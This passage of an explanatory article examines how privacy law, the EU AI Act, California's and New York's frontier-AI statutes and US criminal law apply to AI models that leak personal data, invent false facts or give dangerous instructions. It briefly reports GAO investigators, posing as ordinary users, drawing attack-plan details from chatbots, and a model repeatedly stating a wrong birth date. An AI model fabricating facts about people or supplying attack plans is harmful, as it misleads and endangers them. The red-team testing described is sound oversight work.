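The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If the number came from the weights, the controller is most likely the developer. If it came from the patient list in the booking assistant's instructions, the controller is probably the dentist, who generally must report the leak to the regulator within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If an agent copied it from the club's web page, the club is responsible for publishing it, and whoever runs the agent may be responsible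 for collecting it.

People can ask a controller to correct inaccurate data and, in some circumstances, to erase it. In an ordinary database, an employee can find Marta's record and change it. A model has no such record, and the weights that help it produce her number also help it produce other text. The developer could delete the newsletter from the training data and retrain the model, but retraining for each request would be extremely expensive. Unlearning may only hide the number, and an output filter needs its own record of what to block.

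False answers are harder still, because the model may have made them up. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about him.

### Duties to assess and prevent

For dangerous instructions, the main laws regulate how developers manage risk. The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this group. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial prompts, reduce any systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025 and apply to open-weight models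 too. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These risks include expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

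California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles Quist's rule that a collection of unclassified items should stay unclassified. GAO found that many details in the attack plans it got from chatbots were online, so a developer could argue that those details fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a plan that a model assembles from public facts, because there may be no public source that contains anything similar to the whole plan.

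US criminal law also forbids teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that person intends to use it in a violent federal crime. Prosecutors would struggle to apply this to an automated answer that no employee had read, because the offence requires knowledge or intent.

### Reporting dangerous users

The incident-reporting rules don't generally require a company to report a user who asks for help with an attack. Both the EU and California define reportable incidents largely by harm that has already happened or by a failure of control over the model, so a dangerous answer that nobody has acted on would often not qualify.

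No US law requires AI companies to restrict or disclose queries aimed at planning weapons development or attacks, according to Herald Business's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting on ChatGPT conversations about biological weapons. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not report them to US law enforcement. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is unclear how far this applies to chatbot conversations.

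Senator Hassan, who requested the GAO test, wants to change the US position. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks, according to CBS News. When GAO's report came out, she urged Congress to legislate quickly, MeriTalk reports. She also wants companies to strengthen their safeguards before releasing a model, keep those safeguards up to date, and report illegal activity to the police, according to IBTimes UK.

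A reporting law would have to specify how much suspicion triggers a report. If it covered every question about explosives or pathogens, companies would send the police the conversations of novelists, students and vaccine researchers, but requiring clear evidence of a planned crime would miss people who hide their purpose. GAO's investigators, who posed as ordinary users, would have looked like the people the law was meant to catch.
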